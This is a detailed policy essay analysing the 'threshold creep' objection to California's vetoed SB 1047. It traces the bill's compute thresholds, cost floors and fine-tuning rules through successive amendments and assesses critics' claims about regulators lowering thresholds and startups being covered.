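# The Threshold Creep Objection to California's SB 1047

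## How SB 1047 defined the models it covered

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of very large AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, the Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. When Wiener introduced it, only a handful of companies could afford to train a model large enough to be covered. Some critics doubted that this would last, because a state agency might lower the threshold for coverage, or cheaper computing might bring ordinary startups up to it. Their worry was threshold creep, the extension of a law over time, by either route, to developers its drafters did not have in mind.

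The strength of the threshold creep objection depends on how the bill defined a "covered model", a model whose developer had duties under the bill. Wiener and the committees rewrote that definition several times in seven months.

### Why the bill counted computation

The AI models at issue are huge sets of numbers, called weights, that determine how an input is turned into an output. Training adjusts the weights by repeatedly running data through the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes, not the number per second. Each step, such as multiplying two numbers, is one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

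The bill's compute threshold was 10^26 operations. The final text, archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined a "computing cluster" as linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, which real clusters don't reach.

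Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, usually with far less compute than the original training. It complicates a law like SB 1047 because the company that fine-tunes a model is often not the company that built it, so the law has to specify which one is responsible for the result.

Legislators would like to regulate dangerous models, but nobody knows what a model can do until it has been built and tested. Several of SB 1047's duties began before training, when developers already know roughly how much compute they will use. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, reproduces Wiener's reasoning. He argued that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with training FLOP. The largest models of the day had used only about 10^25, and safety tests had found no hazardous capabilities in them,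 but had found warning signs that substantially larger models might have some. He therefore considered it prudent to test models above 10^26 before release. President Biden's executive order on AI had already used the same figure for federal reporting requirements.

On this argument, the threshold marks when a developer should start looking for danger, and a model above it may turn out to be harmless. The claim is modest and fairly strong. Its weakness is that the harms that worried the bill's drafters, such as help with a biological weapon, depend on particular abilities, and Wiener conceded in his own statement that performance on any individual task is less predictable than the average. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce also argued that small malicious models could be more dangerous than large responsible ones, a problem that no compute threshold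 can fix.

SB 1047 required developers to protect a covered model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write and publish a safety protocol, all before training it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm" (broadly, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage), and could not release it while an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. None of these requirements applied to developers whose models all fell outside the definition.

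### From February to May: 10^26 operations or similar performance

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve texts of the bill. Five of them mark the changes that matter for threshold creep.

| Text | Test for a newly trained model | Control over the compute number |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Legislature only |
| 16 April | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Legislature only, but a new regulator must issue guidance on thresholds |
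| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations, and compute worth more than $100 million | Legislature only; guidance cut back to "information" |
| 20 June | As on 5 June until 2027; then the regulator's number, and more than $100 million | Frontier Model Division, from 2027 |
| Final, August | As on 5 June until 2027; then the agency's number, and more than $100 million | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 |

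As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare leading models. Another clause covered models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability. Similarity was to be judged by industry best practice and standard-setting organisations.

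The same text would have created the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator inside the state's Department of Technology, and given it twelve duties, none of which let it change the 10^26 compute threshold. The duties included reviewing developers' annual certifications, advising the Attorney General, issuing safety guidance, publishing anonymised incident reports and levying fees.

Read literally, the words "in 2024" tied the compute test to a single year. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained in a footnote that they were left over from drafting and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. The California Legislature's text of 8 April struck them from the compute test but kept them in the performance clause, where they set a fixed standard for comparison. By then that clause covered a model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance"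 to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

Suppose that by 2027 better training methods let a developer use 10^25 operations to match the performance that had taken 10^26 in 2024. The performance clause in the earliest versions of SB 1047 would have covered the 2027 model, even though it used a tenth of the compute and the number in the statute had not changed. The definition itself therefore contained a form of creep, because the effective compute threshold would have fallen as methods improved, without any action by a regulator. This was deliberate. The committee recorded concerns that a compute figure alone would soon be insufficient, and described the clause as the way to keep the law applying to models powerful enough to cause critical harm.

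The Chamber of Commerce's coalition complained that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice, and predicted that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year. The committee was more sympathetic to the aim but agreed that the definition lacked clarity, and asked who decides which benchmarks are commonly used. Wiener promised to work on the definition.

Two weeks later, the 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) added what looks like a reply. The new provision required the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance by 1 July 2026 on "technical thresholds and benchmarks" relevant to deciding whether a model was covered. The Division had to consider how much compute had gone into models with and without hazardous capabilities, as well as similar thresholds in federal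 law, and to review the guidance at least every 24 months.

Guidance could not change the 10^26 threshold, because the statute set that figure. But the performance clause named no benchmark or score, so a regulator that supplied both would have had considerable practical influence over how far below 10^26 the bill's coverage extended. The text did not specify how much weight courts and developers should give the guidance. The power to issue it can fairly be called a weak forerunner of the later power.

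The bill still contained the performance clause when the Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, according to FastDemocracy's action history (2024).

### June: the cost floor, then the power to adjust

Two sets of amendments followed in the Assembly, about two weeks apart.

The bill's 5 June text replaced the performance clause with a minimum cost. To be covered, a model now had to be trained using more than 10^26 operations, and that compute had to cost more than $100 million. The cost was based on average market prices for cloud computing, as the developer reasonably assessed them, rather than on what the developer had actually paid, so a company that owned its chips could not avoid coverage by citing low internal costs. From 2026, the $100 million threshold would rise each year with California's consumer price index.

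MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* described the changes that month as Wiener's attempt to address concerns from industry groups. The blogger thezvi, who favoured the bill, objected in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* to the replacement of an "or" with an "and". Under the earlier wording, a model that missed the compute test could still be covered through the performance test, and better training methods widened the law's reach. The "and" required a model to meet both tests, and falling compute prices would narrow that reach. "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further", thezvi wrote, which is correct as a reading of the wording. The change also removed the performance clause on which the worry about small developers had largely rested.

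The amendments of 5 June also reduced the guidance the Division had to give on whether a model was covered. It now had to provide only "information" instead of "technical thresholds and benchmarks". This follows naturally from the main change, since a definition without a performance test has no benchmarks to specify.

The same text introduced a proportional rule for fine-tuned models. A model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original no longer counted as a derivative of it. The rule mattered most to developers who release their weights publicly, because it limited their responsibility for what others later built with them.

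The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, set out the next amendments, which would let the Frontier Model Division update the definition of a covered model from 2027. The Division would have to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and annually afterwards, setting one compute threshold for initial training and another for fine-tuning, under criteria listed in the bill. LegiScan dates the next printed text to 20 June, and the California Legislature's text of 3 July contains the full scheme. The existing thresholds, including 10^26 for initial training, would stay in force until the Division acted, even if it missed the deadline.

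The June scheme also replaced the 25 percent rule with a flat figure. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model. The two rules are close for an original model trained with 10^26 operations, where 25 percent is 2.5 × 10^25, but they diverge as training compute grows. For an original trained with 10^27 operations, the 25 percent threshold would have been 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the flat figure. The flat figure did not yet have a dollar amount attached.

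The Division could not, however, change the $100 million floor for initial training. The committee wrote that the floor was "baked into the definition" and that only future legislation could alter it.

The cost floor entered the bill on 5 June, about two weeks before the agency's express power to adjust the compute number, so the usual account that legislators added the floor in response to that power gets the order wrong. The agency already had some say over thresholds through the April guidance duty, but that duty did not cover the number itself, and the 5 June amendments separately narrowed it. Legislators more likely added the floor to address the vague performance clause that it replaced. The usual account is probably appealing because the committee, in its analysis of 18 June, announced the new power and, in the same few paragraphs, offered the floor as reassurance that the bill would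 not burden smaller developers.

### August: a different agency and a second floor

Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, summarised the next round of changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. According to his summary, they abolished the planned Frontier Model Division in response to complaints about institutional overhead. They gave its power over the compute thresholds to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, along with the jobs of issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. They also expanded the Board of Frontier Models, which the June amendments had created, from five members to nine. Under the final text, the board had to approve the agency's regulations before they took effect, so the agency could not have changed the thresholds alone.

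The August amendments also set a cost floor for fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning compute cost more than $10 million at market cloud prices. Calvin called this threshold permanent and stressed that no government agency could change it. The operations threshold for fine-tuning remained adjustable. *SB 1047* (2024), a summary circulated by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, lists two pairs of thresholds: 10^26 operations and $100 million for a new model, and 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for a fine-tuned one.

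The Legislature passed the bill in that form. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) dates its enrolment, the preparation of the final text for the governor, to 29 August, and LegiScan records that it reached Newsom on 9 September. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The agency's first threshold regulations would have been due on 1 January 2027, so no regulator ever used the power to change the threshold.

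## The objection and its premises

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made the fullest case for threshold creep in a letter to Wiener dated 2 August 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that a16z had earlier published an open letter saying the bill would "stifle open-source AI development", and that a week later Wiener accused the firm and the startup incubator Y Combinator of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". His reply, dated 1 July, also maintained that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. a16z (2024) answered that SB 1047 would burden startups "because of its arbitrary and shifting thresholds". The firm had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, so it had a stake in the argument but also knew the businesses it was describing.

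The word "shifting" covers both routes to threshold creep. One is lowering, where an agency reduces the threshold by regulation. The other is drift, where the threshold stays the same but cheaper hardware and larger budgets carry more developers past it. Both appear within about a page of the letter, although they require different remedies. Fixing the number in the statute would prevent an agency from lowering it, but a legislature worried about drift would want somebody to have the power to raise it.

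### The case for lowering by regulation

The letter's argument about the regulator is short. The Frontier Model Division could change the thresholds from 2027, the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on the process, and startups would therefore probably fall under the Division's authority in growing numbers. Spelled out, this needs four premises:

1. The agency may change the compute number.
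2. Little limits its choice of number.
3. Regulators tend to widen their reach, so it would choose a lower one.
4. A lower number would reach startups.

a16z was right that the agency could change the number, and this kind of power was not unusual: the legal blog Inside Global Tech compared it to the Commerce Department's discretion to adjust the threshold in President Biden's executive order.

The figures in a16z's letter suggest that the compute threshold would have had to fall a long way to reach startups. The letter counted three models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, by outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4. None of these came from a small company. The letter's count reaches dozens (more than 40 in 2023) only with a cutoff of 10^23, a thousandth of the statutory threshold. To be covered, a newly trained model also had to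 cost more than $100 million, a minimum the Division could not change.

The argument therefore depends mainly on how free the agency was to choose, and on which way it would have leaned.

### What limited the agency's choice

When a16z wrote, the bill's current version was the California Legislature's text of 3 July. The table compares that version's limits on the agency with those in AGORA's archived copy of the final text.

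| Limit | 3 July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models the definition must target | Those posing the "greatest risk" of critical harm | Those posing "significant risk" of critical harm |
| What the definition must reflect | Technological developments, scientific literature, widely accepted national and international standards | Same |
| What the agency must take into account | Compute used for covered models found reasonably likely to cause critical harm; similar federal thresholds; the views of academics, industry, government and the open-source community | Same |
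| If the agency adopts no regulation | The old numbers stay in force | Same |
| Board of Frontier Models | Supervises the Division directly | Must approve regulations before they take effect |
| Lowest number the agency may choose | None stated | None stated |

Taken literally, the letter's claim was false, because most of the limits on the Division's discretion were already in the July text and only the requirement of Board approval came later. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had overstated those limits in June when it called the Division's discretion "considerably constrained". The criteria were broad enough to support a wide range of thresholds. An agency that wanted 10^25 could have pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which uses that figure, as an international standard. The bill did not limit how far the threshold could move in one year or require the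 agency to show that small developers would stay outside the law.

The most restrictive words in the July text were probably "greatest risk". The phrase is comparative, so it would be hard to argue that it covers a model well behind the leaders, whereas any number of models can pose a "significant risk". The August amendments thus loosened the agency's instruction but made the procedure stricter.

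The list of required considerations also left out evidence that would help the agency decide whether to lower or raise the threshold. The evidence about dangerous models had to come from covered models, which by definition had already passed the existing threshold, so it could not by itself show that smaller models were dangerous. The June amendments also dropped an earlier instruction to consider models without hazardous capabilities, which is the evidence an agency would most need to raise the threshold. The agency could have found either kind of evidence elsewhere, such as in the scientific literature, but the bill didn't direct it to look.

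The rule that old numbers stand until the agency adopts new ones was no obstacle to an agency determined to go lower.

The Board's value as a safeguard depended on who controlled it. Critics at Context Fund, in *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, described "a politically-controlled agency with unilateral power to set standards" and noted that all five Board seats depended on the Legislature, through either appointment or Senate confirmation, and had no term limits. The final text addressed some of these concerns by capping service at eight consecutive years, barring members from holding a financial interest in companies the Board regulated, and forbidding them to take instructions from anyone. But whoever appointed a member could still have dismissed them at any time, which would have made it hard for members to act independently.

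But political control does not imply a lower threshold. Under the final text, the governor would have appointed five of the nine members, subject to Senate confirmation, and it isn't obvious whether Newsom's appointees would have wanted to raise or lower it. He vetoed the bill, but *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, quotes him as warning in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill targeted.

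### Why the committee wanted an adjustable number

Opponents had evidence that people in Sacramento were thinking about a lower threshold, because the Assembly committee openly discussed one in its June analysis, when it proposed the power to adjust the threshold.

The committee thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. But it expected training data and model designs to improve, and considered it "not unthinkable" that a model trained with 10^25 operations, the scale of the largest models of the day, would eventually be dangerous enough to cause one. It wrote that the definition would need updating in that case, and noted that the European Union's threshold was already 10^25.

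The committee also gave a reason to raise the threshold. Models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, and in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously when models of 10^27, 10^28 and 10^29 existed. Raising the threshold would at least avoid overwhelming the Division, which would have had more certifications to review for every extra covered model. That added work would have been a small but real incentive against lowering the threshold.

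The committee considered the fine-tuning threshold a more serious problem. Under the flat figure of 3 × 10^25 operations, the original developer remained responsible for a model even after other people had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the minimum compute for a new covered model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of such versions. It cited leaked figures, which it warned might be unreliable, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes). OpenAI had also said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The committee put these examples at about 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of the reported training data.

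The committee proposed no replacement figure, but this evidence supports only a lower threshold. A lower fine-tuning threshold would have moved legal duties from the company that built a model to the companies that adapted it, many of them startups. As a16z pointed out, the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. This is the strongest form of the concern about lowering the threshold, and the committee supplied better evidence for it than a16z did.

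### Would the agency have leaned downwards?

The general argument that regulators expand their reach comes mostly from Dean Ball, who writes the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional. In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, written in early 2024, Ball described a two-decade pattern of federal and state executive agencies stretching existing law "to its breaking point" to exercise as much power as they can, and he expected the same with SB 1047. He added that officials with discretion often respond to political currents under both parties, and that AI would probably become more political. In a later post, *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Ball used SB 1047 as a template and suspected that a regulator organised around models "almost guarantees" that many beneficial uses will be blocked or hindered in the long term.

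In *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, attributes to Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen a related warning that if you create regulators, "they will go looking for things to regulate". On this view, the danger comes from having a regulatory body whose staff have nothing else to do.

These are reasonable worries about regulation in general, but they bear only indirectly on the compute threshold. Ball was writing about agencies that read vague statutes broadly and regulators that obstruct useful applications. His rebuttal also predates the power to adjust the threshold by about four months. An agency with express authority to set the threshold has no need to stretch the statute, so what matters is its incentives, which are mixed. In a discussion under one of Ball's posts, one participant argued that slippery slopes "can often slip both ways", since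 the AI industry could use its own lobbyists and campaign donations to keep the Division idle. Another replied that companies could not credibly threaten to leave, because the bill would apply to anyone distributing a model in California. The August amendments weakened Cowen and Ball's argument somewhat by abolishing the Division. The Government Operations Agency already had plenty of other work, although the Board would still have dealt only with frontier models.

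a16z offered a historical precedent, which can be checked. SB 1047, it wrote, brought to mind the American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" to certain countries at speeds that a smartphone now exceeds. For this it cited a Congressional Research Service report. In the January 2006 update of that report, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace what happened to the limits, and the executive branch kept raising them.

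The export controls were based on a computer's speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS. It raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994. From 1996 the rules sorted countries into tiers. For a group that included Russia, China, India and Pakistan, exporters needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for any buyer. By 2001 the limit for that group was 85,000, and in 2002 the Bush administration raised it to 190,000. By then President Clinton had recommended ending the controls.

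The complaint in Washington was that officials loosened the limits too readily. According to the Arms Control Association, reports that American supercomputers had reached Russian and Chinese military research facilities prompted Congress to reverse some of Clinton's changes. The defence authorisation act for 1998 required exporters to notify the government before shipping computers above 2,000 MTOPS to the riskier countries, and the president could raise that level only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing these provisions. The Government Accountability Office found in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that the president's case for the threshold did not fully meet the act's requirements.

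The precedent therefore counts against the premise. Officials with discretion over a computing threshold raised it nearly a thousandfold in ten years, and elected legislators were the ones who tightened the rules. But this is only one case, and the incentives were different. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that officials justified raising the limits by saying that foreign companies sold comparable machines, so strict limits mainly cost American firms sales. A California safety board would have faced less of that pressure. The history is enough to reject a rule that regulators always widen their reach, but it doesn't show that California's would have raised the threshold.

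### Drift

The export controls are a much better precedent for drift. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or thirty to sixty times the 1992 limit. If the Commerce Department had left that limit alone, exporters would have needed licences for ordinary office machines. The power to adjust the limit prevented this, and a16z was objecting to the same kind of power in SB 1047.

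The smartphone comparison needs some care because the export rules measured how fast a machine could run, while SB 1047 counted the total operations used to train a model. a16z gave the speed of an iPhone 14 as 15.8 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the phone would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

To argue that SB 1047 would cover more models over time, a16z cited figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. Three models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none sixteen months earlier, and the number above 10^23 had risen from fewer than 10 in 2021 to more than 40 in 2023. The firm concluded that the number of covered models would "likely at least triple within the year" and that, given Moore's Law, it was "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many startups.

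The growth figures are useful, but the conclusions don't follow from them. The bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, but a16z compared it with the compute used to train three models from scratch. None of those had reached 10^26, so the number of covered models was zero, and tripling it would still have given zero. A fourfold rise in compute per model also doesn't imply a threefold rise in the number of models above the threshold, because that number depends on how many developers are close behind the leaders.

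The same growth rate is better used to estimate when models would cross the threshold. Training compute that starts at 10^25 operations and grows 4.1-fold a year reaches 10^26 in about twenty months. This supports the narrower claim that the bill would soon cover the largest developers, as intended, and would later cover others if their training runs grew at the same pace.

Most startups' training compute probably wouldn't grow that fast. Moore's Law, as a16z described it, doubles the number of transistors on a chip every two years at little extra cost. If that is a rough guide to computing per dollar, it accounts for growth of about 1.4-fold a year. The remaining factor of nearly three has to come from sources such as larger clusters, longer training runs or chips that improve faster than Moore's Law, and much of that costs money. A startup with a fixed budget that relied on Moore's Law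 alone would need between six and seven years to increase its training compute tenfold. From the New World, a newsletter opposed to the bill, was more careful about timing. It called the threshold a "moving target" and predicted that the bill would cover at least one model within a year and a wide range in roughly four.

Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, gave a different reason to expect drift in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024). Midha argued that as algorithms became more efficient, models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations would match the abilities of a 2024 model trained with that many, so "this threshold would quickly expand to cover many more models".

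Midha's efficiency argument is backwards under a plain count of operations, because a model that needs fewer operations falls below the threshold, however capable it is. The argument fits the February text, whose similar-performance clause also covered efficient models, and Ball had made much the same point about that version. But amendments removed the clause on 5 June, and Midha's interview appeared on 19 June. The interview even discusses the $100 million cost floor that the same amendments introduced. Midha's other point, that falling computing costs would make 10^26 operations easier to afford, describes drift correctly, though the cost floor was meant to exclude the cheaper runs.

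Greater efficiency could still have widened the bill's reach if the agency had responded by lowering the compute threshold. The agency would have had good reason to do so if small, efficient models became dangerous, which is the situation in which the Assembly committee imagined moving towards 10^25. Midha's argument therefore works better as a prediction that regulators would lower the threshold than as an account of drift.

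## What the $100 million floor prevented and what it left open

If the agency had lowered the compute threshold, either because small, efficient models had become dangerous or simply because it wanted a wider law, the cost floor would still have limited which newly trained models the law covered. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that such a model had to meet both tests and that the agency controlled only the compute threshold.

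### When a lower number changes nothing

The bill covered a model if its training used more operations than the agency's compute threshold and those operations cost more than $100 million at market prices. A model therefore had to exceed whichever was larger, the agency's threshold or the number of operations $100 million would buy.

The agency could set T as low as it liked, but lowering it below F/p had no effect. Covering a model whose training compute cost less than $100 million would have required a new statute rather than a regulation.

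How much discretion this left the agency depends on the price of computing. For example, a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second performs 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour. If it rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, while a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. The table compares that price with two lower ones.

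| Rent per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations $100 million buys | Effect of lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | Adds models costing between $100 million and $139 million |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 | None |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 | None |

At $2 per GPU-hour, cutting the compute threshold by 90 percent would have lowered the effective threshold by only 28 percent, because the $100 million floor would still have applied. A startup with a $14 million training run would have remained far outside the law. The compute and cost thresholds coincide at $1.44 per GPU-hour, and below that price the floor alone determines which models are covered.

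Actual prices in 2024 were probably close to that crossover. The law firm Foley (2024) put the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million. thezvi cited a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that came to $70 million, or $110 million on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. At $110 million, the agency could at most have added models costing between $100 million and $110 million, and at $70 million it could have added none.

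This is the basis for Zvi Mowshowitz's statement in *Guide to SB 1047* that the agency could raise the thresholds but "cannot lower them". That misdescribes the agency's legal powers, since the bill set no minimum for the number of operations. Mowshowitz was really predicting prices. He was very confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027, when the power to adjust began, and in that case lowering the operations threshold would have had no effect. Given Clark's figures, his prediction was very likely to hold for newly trained models.

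It was less safe for fine-tuning, where the final text paired 3 × 10^25 operations with a $10 million floor. For the floor alone to determine which fine-tuned models were covered, each operation had to cost a third as much as for a new model. In the example above, the rent would have to fall to 48 cents an hour. Even at Clark's lower estimate, 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost $21 million, so prices would still have had to fall by about half. Mowshowitz presumed that they would, but if they hadn't, the agency could have brought more fine-tuned models under the bill by lowering the compute threshold.

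### The gap in the fine-tuning rule

From June until August, the fine-tuning rule had an adjustable compute threshold and no cost floor. At $2 per GPU-hour, a threshold of 10^24 operations would have covered a fine-tuning run costing $1.4 million, and a threshold of 10^23 one costing $140,000. Those amounts are a hundredth and a thousandth of the cost of 10^26 operations. Whoever paid for the run would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties that followed.

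The threshold creep objection was right about the bill's text on this point, and the bill's defenders described that text badly. The $100 million claim in Wiener's letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), was incorrect, as a16z replied, because the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Wiener conceded the point elsewhere in the letter, writing that a developer had to spend $100 million on training "or use massive amounts of compute significantly finetuning a model". "Massive" fitted the initial figure of 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $42 million at $2 an hour, but nothing in the bill required the figure to stay that high.

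Both sides could claim to be right because they were counting different costs. Any fine-tuned model that the bill covered derived from a model that had cost more than $100 million. But the company that fine-tuned it could have spent far less, and that company would have had the new duties.

The gap was narrower than a16z suggested, though. It applied only when the original model was a covered model, and none existed yet. The risk fell on companies that would fine-tune the largest models from 2027 onwards. Some of these would have been startups working with openly released weights, and a16z had good reason to worry about them.

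a16z went further and claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, since the definition of a "covered model derivative" included copies with other kinds of modification and set no threshold for them. This misreads what the definition was for. It determined which modified copies the original developer had to answer for. A person became a developer only by training a covered model, or by fine-tuning one with enough compute to reach the threshold. A startup that connected a covered model to its own software did neither.

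The August amendments closed most of the gap with the $10 million floor. At $2 an hour, $10 million buys 7.2 × 10^24 operations, so a threshold of 10^24 would have had the same effect as one of 7.2 × 10^24, and the $1.4 million run would have been exempt. Openly released models may already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning, so, according to Calvin, the amendments also made clear that a person had obligations only after doing the entire threshold amount themselves. Companies could try to avoid the obligations by splitting a large run between them, but Calvin and Mowshowitz both expected courts to recognize coordinated evasion.

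By lowering the compute threshold, the agency could still have brought fine-tuning runs costing between $10 million and about $42 million under the law, again assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Few startups spend that much on fine-tuning a single model, but this was the one place in the final bill where lowering a threshold by regulation could have extended coverage substantially.

### Startups with more than $100 million

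The floor counted money spent on computing, so a well-funded startup could exceed it. a16z argued that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above $100 million, citing as evidence that many, including several in its own portfolio, had raised well over that amount.

Money raised is a poor measure of the cost of a training run. The floor applied to each model separately, and only to its compute. A startup that raised $300 million, spent half of it on computing and divided that equally between three models would have spent $50 million on each, and the bill would have covered none of them. To come under the bill, the company would have had to spend more than $100 million on compute for one model and also exceed the operations threshold.

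However, a startup that did so would have been covered, because SB 1047 had no exemption for young companies or for companies with little revenue. Some later laws added a revenue test. Wiener's statements obscured the bill's coverage of startups. The letter of 1 July described the covered developers as "only large labs, not startups", and according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, Wiener had made the same promise at the town hall event where he announced the floor. He made a more defensible claim in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, which said that the $100 million threshold excluded "the vast majority of AI developers".

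Mowshowitz had little sympathy for a company that could spend $100 million on one model and still called itself too small to comply. He cited a prediction market's 81 percent chance that an audit would be available for under $500,000, which is half a percent of the minimum training cost. The market was very lightly traded, and audits were only one of the duties, so this is weak evidence about the total burden, but it suggests that the yearly audit wouldn't have been ruinous for a company at the floor.

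a16z's objection is stronger as a point about future training budgets. If investors came to fund $150 million training runs as readily as they once funded $50 million ones, more startups would cross the $100 million floor, and the annual adjustment for consumer prices would do little to prevent it. The floor did protect startups from the effect of cheaper hardware, because a $20 million run would stay below it however many operations the money bought.

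### What counted towards the $100 million

Midha complained that nobody could say whether the $100 million included data purchases, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs, payments for human feedback, or the cost of a base model that somebody else had built.

The bill settled several of these questions. The floor counted only the cost of computing power, which excluded data, salaries and payments to human raters. The text Midha was discussing already had this limit. The cost of someone else's base model fell mostly under the separate fine-tuning rule.

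The bill did not say whether abandoned or experimental runs counted toward the final model's training compute. It was also unclear how the bill would have treated a company that took another developer's model from just below the threshold and trained it until the combined compute was above it. The fine-tuning rule would not have applied, because the final text defined fine-tuning as further training of a covered model, and the original model was not covered. It is uncertain whether the first developer's compute would have counted under the main rule.

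The most awkward problem, which Midha didn't raise, was that the same number of operations costs different amounts on different chips, and "average market prices" doesn't specify a chip. Clark's two estimates for 10^26 operations, $70 million and $110 million, fall on opposite sides of the floor. Two developers that used the same amount of training compute could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether the bill applied, and both might have called their assessment reasonable.

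The complaint is weakened because only developers spending close to $100 million would have needed to worry about which side of the threshold they were on. Midha feared for academics and small teams, but a team with a $5 million training run would know it was far below the threshold.

### Whether the floor itself could fall

The Legislature could always have lowered the floor. Engine (2024), a group that lobbies for startups, wrote in a letter to Wiener that policymakers might revise the threshold downwards once developers could do more with less, "like the federal income tax over time".

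Engine was right that this could happen, and the Assembly committee had said in June what might prompt it. But Congress extended the income tax by passing statutes, and California would have had to do the same, with votes in both houses and the governor's signature. A legislature can also pass a new law aimed at small developers without SB 1047. At most, amending an existing statute may be politically easier than passing a new one, which is a reason for caution about any first law on a subject and has little to do with how SB 1047 set its thresholds.

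Engine also warned in its letter that regulators might move the compute threshold up to follow the frontier, "leading more activities and entities to be impacted". This is backwards, because a higher threshold covers fewer models.

The floor's legal status was nonetheless widely misunderstood. Mowshowitz reports hearing of an informal survey in which only about 25 percent of people were confident that the $100 million threshold could not be lowered. The figure is second-hand, with no sample size or question wording, and some respondents may have been thinking of the Legislature, which could have lowered the threshold. But the confusion is plausible, because the bill contained one adjustable threshold and one fixed one for the same models, and much of the public argument referred only to "the threshold".

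### The opposite complaint

thezvi complained that the floor would weaken the law over time. For example, if the $2 rental price halved every two years, roughly in line with Moore's Law, a run of 10^27 operations would cost about $87 million after eight years. The law wouldn't cover that run, even though it is ten times the size that the bill originally treated as worth testing. The agency could do nothing about this, because lowering the compute threshold would not cover a run that costs less than $100 million.

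In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection conceded that the Legislature might have to change the floor if the cost of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and models of that size proved broadly capable of causing critical harm. By Clark's lower estimate, the cost was already below $100 million.

thezvi offered some reassurance. By the time $100 million bought a very capable model, other companies would have spent far more and trained a bigger one, so the most advanced models would still be covered. That helps if the main purpose is to discover new dangers early. It helps less if a model's danger depends on what it can do, whatever its rank, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon does not become harmless when a better one appears.

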